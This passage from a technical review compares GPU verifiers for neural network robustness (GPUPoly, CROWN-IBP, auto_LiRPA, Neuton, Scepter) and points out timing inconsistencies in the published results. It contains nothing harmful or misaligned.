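An appendix to the paper plots the distribution of GPUPoly's running times on each network. For the three ordinary networks, the medians in the table lie well outside the plotted range, which is impossible if both describe the same runs. The ranges below are approximate because they come from the axes of the plots.

| Network | Median in the table | Range in the plot | Speedup from the table | Speedup from the plot |
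|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 9.06 ms | 40–120 ms | 920 | 70–210 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 8.04 ms | 40–65 ms | 1,900 | 230–375 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,000 | 266 ms | 500–1,100 ms | 1,000 | 250–540 |

The slower times fit the text much better. Speedups of 190 on the first network and 250 on the second would mean medians of 44 ms and 60 ms, both within the plotted ranges. For the third network, a speedup of 250 requires a median close to the slow end of its plotted range. The text and the plots may therefore come from one set of measurements and the table from another, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

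Later measurements don't show which set is right. Murray reports average times of 104 to 631 ms per image for GPUPoly in double precision, but on different fully connected networks and an Nvidia A10 GPU. GPUPoly seems to have been hundreds of times faster than DeepPoly on ordinary networks, and perhaps more than a thousand times faster.

With either set, the speedup is at least ten times larger on the DiffAI networks. Early termination, which the CPU program lacks, probably explains the difference. Convolutional structure can't be the main reason, because the ordinary convolutional network has about the same speedup as the fully connected ones.

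None of the six networks was trained with PGD. On their conference poster, Müller and colleagues call PGD-trained networks an exception, for which GPUPoly "has the same runtime as DeepPoly". They probably mean the complete DeepPoly analysis on a GPU, not the CPU program. Zhong and colleagues needed 29 hours to analyze one image with the CPU program on a ResNet18 at ε = 0.002. GPUPoly's median on the PGD-trained ResNet18 at the same ε was 397 seconds, about 260 times faster, although the machines and the networks' training differed.

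### Against CROWN-IBP

According to Müller and colleagues, CROWN-IBP was the most precise existing verifier that could scale to these networks. Each cell in the last two columns shows the number of images proved robust and the median time per image. The values after "CROWN-IBP" in the second column are part of the networks' names and are presumably the ε used in training.

| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
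|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3,010 neurons | ordinary | 8/255 | 9,844 | 0 (0.13 ms) | 7,291 (9.06 ms) |
| MNIST, 88,000 | ordinary | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 (0.30 ms) | 8,885 (266 ms) |
| CIFAR10, 3,010 | ordinary | 1/500 | 5,607 | 0 (0.20 ms) | 4,519 (8.04 ms) |
| MNIST, 48,000 | DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 (0.22 ms) | 8,809 (0.54 ms) |
| CIFAR10, 62,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,599 | 1,654 (0.32 ms) | 2,650 (0.73 ms) |
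| CIFAR10, 230,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,615 | 1,672 (0.90 ms) | 2,838 (4.54 ms) |
| MNIST, 176,000 | CROWN-IBP, 0.2 | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 (0.19 ms) | 7,122 (9.04 ms) |
| MNIST, 176,000 | CROWN-IBP, 0.4 | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 (0.19 ms) | 9,338 (2.92 ms) |
| CIFAR10, 230,000 | CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 2/255 | 7,082 | 5,450 (0.82 ms) | 5,588 (12.3 ms) |
| CIFAR10, 230,000 | CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 (0.27 ms) | 3,298 (3.83 ms) |

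On the ordinary networks, GPUPoly proved 20,695 images robust and CROWN-IBP proved none. CROWN-IBP was 40 to 890 times faster there, going by the table, but the speed is of no use if every proof fails. (The text says "over 2,000x", which would put GPUPoly's median on the 88,000-neuron network above 600 ms. That again agrees with the plot and not with the table.)

On the seven networks trained for verification, GPUPoly proved 8,863 more images than CROWN-IBP, but the gain varied widely between networks. The three DiffAI networks account for 5,659 of these images, and GPUPoly took only two to five times as long as CROWN-IBP on them. On the MNIST network with 48,000 neurons, for example, it proved 3,497 more images and took just over half a millisecond per image.

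Of the other 3,204 images, all but 153 come from the one CROWN-IBP network that was tested at a larger ε than the one in its name. On the remaining three networks, GPUPoly took about 15 times as long and proved only 6, 138 and 9 more images. These small gains fit the earlier finding that intervals are nearly sufficient for a network trained to suit them, but the large gain on the first network suggests that the advantage of intervals may disappear when ε exceeds the value used in training.

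At the table's median of 266 ms per image, GPUPoly would take about 44 minutes to process the 9,901 images for the 88,000-neuron network. That is acceptable for a single evaluation, but training recomputes the bounds for every image many times, so even a 15-fold slowdown could be prohibitive.

### Residual networks

The available CROWN-IBP program didn't support residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own version. They describe it as being as precise as the original but slower, because it lacks many optimizations, such as processing images in batches. The table cells again show the number of proofs and the median time.

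| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Their CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny, 12 layers | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 (5.3 s) | 651 (11.7 s) |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 (60 s) | 648 (397 s) |
| ResNetTiny, 12 layers | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 (5 s) | 244 (4.03 ms) |
| SkipNet18 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 (40 s) | 260 (16.5 ms) |
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 (26 s) | 268 (16.9 ms) |
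| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 (59 s) | 229 (34.5 ms) |

GPUPoly proved 1,299 images robust on the PGD networks, where CROWN-IBP proved none, and 1,001 on the DiffAI networks, where CROWN-IBP proved 581.

The reported times don't allow a fair comparison with CROWN-IBP on the DiffAI networks. GPUPoly appears to be more than a thousand times faster on every one of them, but it performs most of the same steps as CROWN-IBP, starting with an interval pass and finishing with back-substitution from the output. A comparable implementation of CROWN-IBP should therefore take about as long as GPUPoly or less, as it did on the other ten networks. The substitute implementation of CROWN-IBP took 5 seconds on a network with 311,000 neurons, while the original took 0.9 milliseconds on one with 230,000. The difference in network size can explain only a small part of that gap.

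### What does 34.5 milliseconds measure?

The paper's abstract highlights GPUPoly's result for ResNet34, a network with about a million neurons. When the network was trained with DiffAI, GPUPoly took a median of about 34.5 ms per image and proved the network robust on 229 of the 356 images it classified correctly, or 64%.

The training that makes this speed possible lowers accuracy. ResNet34 classified only 356 of the 1,000 test images correctly, and for 77% of the images, either the label was wrong or GPUPoly found no proof. The two versions of ResNet18 allow a more direct comparison, with 823 images classified correctly after PGD training and 372 after DiffAI training.

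Their median times also differed greatly, at 16.9 ms with DiffAI training and 397 seconds with PGD training, so 34.5 ms does not reliably predict the time for other networks of this size. At 397 seconds each, the 823 images for the PGD network would take almost four days.

Complete back-substitution took GPUPoly 492 seconds per image on the DiffAI-trained ResNet34 that Singh and colleagues tested, even with a much smaller ε. GPUPoly must have skipped nearly all of this work for a typical image in the 2021 experiments, so 34.5 ms is also not the time for complete back-substitution.

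For some images it could not. The plots in the appendix of Müller and colleagues show a long tail of slow runs for the DiffAI networks and none for the PGD networks:

| Network | Training | Median | Slowest times, approximately | Slowest / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | DiffAI | 4.03 ms | 0.6 s | 150 |
| SkipNet18 | DiffAI | 16.5 ms | 14 s | 850 |
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 16.9 ms | 7 s | 410 |
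| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 34.5 ms | 16 s | 460 |
| ResNetTiny | PGD | 11.7 s | 14 s | 1.2 |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 397 s | 500 s | 1.3 |

Müller and colleagues attribute the tail to early termination. On a robustly trained network, early termination settles almost all neurons quickly for most images, so the run is very short. When early termination fails, GPUPoly must carry many rows back through the network. These failures probably compound, since looser bounds in one layer can leave more neurons unstable in the next. On the PGD networks, early termination saves little for any image, so all images take roughly the same time.

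With such a tail, the median is a poor basis for estimating the total time. If every image took 34.5 ms, GPUPoly would finish all 356 images on ResNet34 in 12 seconds, but a single image at the end of the tail takes longer than that. The paper reports no averages, which would show how long the whole test took. The slow cases may matter more than the typical one to a user who needs an answer within a fixed time, such as a training program or a verifier that splits one problem into many.

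Müller and colleagues once reported a very different headline time for ResNet34. In the abstract on the website of MLSys, the conference where they presented the work, the time is about 22 seconds. In the nearly identical abstract on their research group's website, it is 34.5 ms, about 640 times less. They don't explain the change. A switch from the average to the median can't fully account for it, because the longest plotted time for ResNet34 is around 16 seconds, so the average of the plotted times can't be 22 seconds.

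## How do tensor libraries and compilers run the same analysis?

GPUPoly relies on GPU functions that its developers wrote by hand for one analysis. Anyone who wants a different relaxation or a new type of layer has to write and tune more of this code. A verifier can instead express back-substitution in the operations of a tensor library such as PyTorch, which many developers already use to train and run their networks. A *tensor* is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and these libraries include fast GPU code for multiplying, adding and reshaping tensors.

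Back-substitution suits a tensor library because each step is a matrix product. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of bounds to solve optimization problems, points out that a GPU can therefore bound many outputs over many boxes in one batch. If the coefficient matrix for one image is 500 × 500, the matrices for 100 images form a 100 × 500 × 500 tensor, and one library call can multiply all of them.

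This convenience has two drawbacks. Ordinary library calls store and process the many zeros in convolutional networks, which takes time and memory. The calls also come from a program on the CPU, which has to determine the GPU's next operation.

### Patches in auto_LiRPA

auto_LiRPA treats a network as a *computational graph*, in which each node is an operation such as a convolution, an addition or a ReLU. Each type of operation has a rule for moving a linear bound from its output to its inputs. A new architecture therefore needs no new code if the library has rules for all its operations.

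This was a large advance over the first CROWN program. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which introduced auto_LiRPA, lists that program as CPU code for fully connected networks. According to the auto_LiRPA documentation, PyTorch can also differentiate the computed bounds, so a training program can adjust the weights to tighten them.

Convolutional layers needed their own version of CROWN because CROWN uses a lot of memory. According to its README, auto_LiRPA added a memory-efficient GPU version for these layers in October 2020. This version stores the coefficients as *patches*. Like a row in GPUPoly, each patch holds one neuron's coefficients for only the window of earlier neurons that the neuron depends on.

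Patches overlap, which complicates the ReLU step. Suppose three neurons each read three of five ReLUs, whose lines have slopes λ0 to λ4. The slopes for the three patches are (λ0, λ1, λ2), (λ1, λ2, λ3) and (λ2, λ3, λ4). The program has to arrange the five slopes into this 3 × 3 array before it can multiply them with the patches entry by entry.

Building on a common library also makes some extensions easy. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a network's weights over several GPUs with only about 100 lines of code, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide fully connected networks. They found that the adjustable ReLU slopes, rather than the weights, are the main memory problem during branch and bound, because each neuron under analysis has its own set. auto_LiRPA has an option that makes all neurons in a layer share one set, which saves memory on very large models but gives the optimizer less freedom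 to tighten each bound.

### From a short description to tensor code

auto_LiRPA can run only the analyses that its developers have programmed. Neuton, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* introduced in 2025, generates the tensor code from a short description. The user writes the description in a language called ConstraintFlow, from the point of view of a single neuron. For DeepPoly, it gives the lines for each type of neuron and says to keep substituting them, by the sign of each coefficient, until only inputs remain. This takes 27 lines. The eight analyses in the paper take between 11 and 67 lines each.

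To run the description on a whole layer, Neuton has to add steps that it leaves out. The toy network shows how this can go wrong. The last step for the upper bound of x8 combines the row (0.5, −1) with a matrix whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coefficient should multiply the first row of the matrix and the second coefficient the second row, which gives

0.5·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (−0.5, 1.5)

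If the program lines up the coefficients with the columns instead, it gets (1, 0). Both versions run without an error because the sizes match. Neuton avoids such mistakes by tracking what each dimension of a tensor stands for.

A direct translation would also waste memory. It would copy the coefficients and the matrix until their sizes match, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the results. For a layer of 500 neurons in a network with 4,000 neurons in total, the intermediate tensor would have 500 × 4,000 × 4,000 = 8 billion entries, or 32 GB in single precision. Neuton replaces these steps with one matrix product, whose result has 2 million entries.

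Neuton uses arithmetic to choose between the upper and lower lines for each coefficient. It splits the row (0.5, −1) into a positive part, (0.5, 0), and a negative part, (0, −1). For an upper bound, it multiplies the positive part by the upper lines and the negative part by the lower lines, then adds the two products.

### Stencils, windows and diagonals

Neuton stores coefficients in a format called g-BCSR, which divides a large tensor into blocks that match the network's layers. Everything outside the blocks has one default value, usually zero. The table shows the four most important block types and how many numbers each would store for two layers of 65,536 neurons (64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid). Convolutions use 3 × 3 filters.

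| Block | Where it occurs | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| dense | fully connected layer | 4.3 billion |
| diagonal | lines of a ReLU layer | 65,536 |
| stencil | convolution, one filter for all positions | 36,864 |
| window | convolution after a ReLU, separate coefficients for each position | 38 million |

The types of two blocks determine the type of their product. A stencil times a diagonal block gives a window block, because the ReLUs at different positions can have different slopes. A window block times another stencil gives a wider window block. Any product with a dense block is dense. A run that starts in a convolutional layer therefore changes from stencils to windows at the first ReLU and never changes back.

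In the Neuton experiments, DeepPoly and three similar analyses took 32 times as long on average without the rewriting into matrix products, and about three times as long without the block format. Both also affect which networks fit in memory. Removing the rewriting raised peak memory by a factor of at least 31 in the analyses that use back-substitution, and removing the blocks raised it by a factor of 8.6 across all eight analyses.

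On a CPU, the generated DeepPoly code ran at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA, which is good for code not written by hand. It did much worse on a GPU. Singh and colleagues later measured DeepPoly at 26 seconds per image with Neuton and 1.5 seconds with auto_LiRPA on a residual network with 312,000 neurons. Neuton has to determine the blocks of every product at run time, and this extra work takes up a larger share of the running time on a fast GPU.

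### Working out the shapes in advance

Scepter, which Singh and colleagues introduced in November 2026, starts from the programs that Neuton generates and moves this extra work out of the analysis. It relies on the fact that the shape of each coefficient matrix depends on the network's architecture, whereas the numbers in it also depend on the weights and the input box.

Singh and colleagues explain this with the small one-dimensional network mentioned earlier, which has seven inputs, a width-3 convolution, five ReLUs, another width-3 convolution and three outputs. Call the weights of the first filter v0, v1, v2 and those of the second w0, w1, w2. To keep the example short, assume that the second filter has no negative weights, so that a lower bound uses only the ReLUs' lower lines, with slopes λ0 to λ4. Back-substitution from the outputs produces three matrices:

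| Variables in the bound | Block | Width | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU outputs | stencil | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU inputs | window | 3 | 9 |
| network inputs | window | 5 | 15 |

In the first matrix, all three outputs share the weights w0, w1, w2. In the second, the first output has the coefficients w0·λ0, w1·λ1 and w2·λ2, while the second output has w0·λ1, w1·λ2 and w2·λ3. In the third, each output depends on five inputs, and the first output's coefficient for the third input is

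w0·λ0·v2 + w1·λ1·v1 + w2·λ2·v0

A new input box can change the slopes, and therefore this number, but not the width, which follows from the filter widths and the stride: (3 − 1)·1 + 3 = 5. A program can work out the third matrix's shape from the second one's without knowing the numbers in either.

Scepter turns the whole analysis into a fixed list of tensor operations. It first runs the program on tensors with shapes but no numbers, recording every block and loop, and then writes out the loops. The list works for any weights and input box, but a different architecture or batch size needs a new one. Preparing it is therefore most useful when someone analyses the same architecture many times.

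The way Neuton chooses which neurons to substitute next had to change first. Neuton selects those with nonzero coefficients, so each step depends on numbers from the previous one. Scepter uses the network's connections instead. It may substitute a line for a neuron whose coefficient is zero, which adds some arithmetic but leaves the bound unchanged.

Because BoxPoly skips the back-substitution of stable neurons, some decisions must still be made during the analysis. The number of unstable neurons depends on the input box, so Scepter prepares code for groups with a fixed number of rows, one per unstable neuron, and fills up the last group with copies of a row. For example, if the groups had 100 rows and 230 neurons were unstable, Scepter would run three groups and discard the 70 extra results.

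### Why the GPU was waiting

A CPU program normally sends operations to the GPU ahead of time, so the GPU can start the next one as soon as it finishes the last. This stops working when the program needs a result from the GPU to choose the next operation. The CPU has to wait for that result, and the GPU is then idle until the CPU sends more work.

Suppose each GPU operation takes 20 microseconds and each decision takes 80. The GPU is then busy for only 20 of every 100 microseconds. If all the decisions are made beforehand, the GPU is almost never idle, and the analysis runs nearly five times as fast. But if each operation takes 20 milliseconds, the same decisions add less than half a percent to the running time. Making the decisions beforehand should therefore help most on small networks, where operations are short.

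Singh and colleagues measured how long the GPU was idle during DeepPoly and how often the programs copied data from the GPU to the CPU. Besides auto_LiRPA, GPUPoly and Neuton, they tested IVAN, a library for re-verifying networks after small changes. Scepter's median number of copies was zero.

| System | GPU idle time compared with Scepter | Median copies to the CPU per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 128 times as long | 127 |
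| auto_LiRPA | 14 times | 281 |
| GPUPoly | 3.5 times | 100 |
| IVAN | 2.7 times | 6 |

Most of Neuton's idle time must come from the CPU work between GPU operations rather than from copying, because it spent only 2.3 times as long as Scepter on copying. GPUPoly's 100 copies are also few per image, because it analyses images one at a time and many of the batches had 100 images.

IVAN kept the GPU nearly as busy as Scepter did but took 22 times as long on average, so idle time does not explain all of the difference in speed. The gap was largest on convolutional networks. IVAN took more than 300 times as long on three small ones for CIFAR10, compared with 14 times as long on fully connected networks with six layers of 500 neurons. IVAN also needed 11 times as much memory on average, so it probably stores and multiplies many zeros that the other systems skip.

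### How much faster is it?

The evaluation covered 44 networks, from 110 neurons to 13.6 million, on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The table gives each other system's running time for DeepPoly divided by Scepter's, as a geometric mean over the networks that both systems completed. If they did not both complete every network in a group, the number that both completed is in brackets.

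| Networks | auto_LiRPA | GPUPoly | Neuton | IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 with fewer than 10,000 neurons | 8.5 | 6.0 | 32 | 22 (26) |
| 7 with 10,000 to 100,000 | 2.9 | 6.6 (6) | 26 | none completed |
| 7 with 100,000 to 1 million | 1.95 (6) | 9.3 | 31 (3) | none completed |
| all completed networks | 5.7 | 6.6 | 31 | 22 |

Almost two thirds of the networks are small, so the averages in the last row mostly reflect those. Scepter's advantage over auto_LiRPA falls from a factor of 8.5 on small networks to just under 2 on large ones, and the second figure is more relevant to anyone verifying large networks. The drop is expected if the advantage comes mostly from removing CPU decisions.

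Scepter's advantage over GPUPoly grows with network size instead. On the small networks, Scepter could analyse up to 100 images at once while GPUPoly analysed one at a time, but on the large networks both analysed one at a time. GPUPoly also protects against rounding errors, which Scepter's guarantee does not cover, and this probably accounts for part of the remaining gap.

On some networks, the 2021 program GPUPoly is still competitive with Scepter using BoxPoly. GPUPoly took 3.5 times as long on average, but on the DiffAI-trained ResNetTiny it took 194 milliseconds to Scepter's 190, and on a fully connected network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons it was about 20% faster. LUNA, another recent program for computing such bounds, took 3.7 times as long as Scepter with BoxPoly.

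Scepter passes its list of operations to torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which can combine several operations into one. In a test on ten networks, compiling contributed less than specialization did. For DeepPoly, specialization alone made Neuton's program 10.6 times faster, and compiling the result gave another factor of 1.8. Compiling Neuton's original program made it at least 2.2 times slower. The decisions in the code forced the compiler to break each program into hundreds of small pieces, which left few operations to combine.

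On a four-core CPU, Scepter ran DeepPoly 2.0 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 5.6 times faster than Neuton. These gains are smaller than on the GPU, which fits the explanation based on waiting, since a CPU takes longer to do the arithmetic, so the decisions take up a smaller share of the total time.

### ResNet50 and VGG-16

Scepter was the only system that completed DeepPoly on the two largest networks. The times are for a single image.

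| Network | Neurons | ε | Scepter, DeepPoly | Scepter, BoxPoly | GPUPoly, BoxPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (CIFAR10) | 2.94 million | 0.00004 | 190 s | 99 s | 664 s |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 13.6 million | 0.000075 | 909 s | 509 s | not completed |

auto_LiRPA completed both networks with CROWN-IBP, in 0.4 and 3.0 seconds, but not with DeepPoly or BoxPoly. The complete verifier alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of GPU memory on ResNet50 and reached the time limit on VGG-16.

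GPUPoly may have failed to complete DeepPoly on ResNet50 only because of the time limit Singh and colleagues set. On ResNet34, GPUPoly took 10.8 times as long as Scepter. At the same ratio, it would need about 2,050 seconds on ResNet50, twice the limit.

VGG-16 is less demanding than one would expect from its neuron count, because its widest layers are close to the input. The first two convolutional layers have 3.2 million neurons each. A dense matrix between them would take 41 TB in single precision, but storing only the entries in each neuron's 3 × 3 window across 64 channels takes 7.4 GB. Rows from the second layer also cross only one layer before reaching the input. Rows that start near the output cross the most layers, but there are far fewer of them.

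Even so, 4,096 rows from a fully connected layer would take 53 GB when they reach one of those wide layers, not counting the matrix for the next step. Scepter processes rows in groups to reduce memory use, as GPUPoly does with its chunks.

The perturbations in these tests were extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, which is 98 times the ε for ResNet50 and 52 times the ε for VGG-16. The original is the only 8-bit image in either box, so even a successful proof would not cover visible changes to a stored picture. The GPUPoly experiments on PGD-trained residual networks used an ε 50 times as large as the one for ResNet50.

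It is also unclear whether Scepter proved any images robust for these networks. Singh and colleagues write that it "certifies both" networks, but they report running times for them, not how many images it proved robust. The times show that Scepter can compute DeepPoly's bounds at this scale, but not that the bounds are tight enough to prove robustness.

The small ε matters less for the DeepPoly times themselves than for BoxPoly's, which could rise considerably with a larger ε.

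Specialization doesn't change how many substitutions DeepPoly needs. VGG-16 has 16 affine layers, so a complete analysis still takes 120 matrix products for each bound direction. Specialization also doesn't change the lines that enclose each ReLU, so running faster doesn't let DeepPoly prove more images robust. At 909 seconds per image, analyzing 10,000 images would take 105 days on one GPU.

### More proofs through splitting

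Faster bounds can lead to new proofs if the verifier splits the input box, because it can check more of the smaller boxes in the same time. Preparation also helps most in this case, since the network stays the same for millions of boxes.

Singh and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks from the verification competition. The first, lsnc_relu, has 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. They ran the same splitting procedure with Scepter's DeepPoly and with auto_LiRPA's, allowing 25 seconds per property. Scepter proved all 80, each within 19 seconds, while auto_LiRPA proved 12. Scepter checked a median of 6.3 million boxes per second, and its throughput was 5.4 times auto_LiRPA's.

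The difference between 80 and 12 proofs depends heavily on the time limit. On the 12 properties that both versions proved, Scepter was 5.9 times faster. If the same ratio holds for the others, auto_LiRPA would need at most about 113 seconds for each, so a two-minute limit might have removed the gap.

The second benchmark, Cersyve, checks safety certificates for nine control systems. With 100 seconds for each of 36 problems, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32. Both found 18 counterexamples, and Scepter proved one more property. Scepter was 3.4 times faster on the problems both solved.
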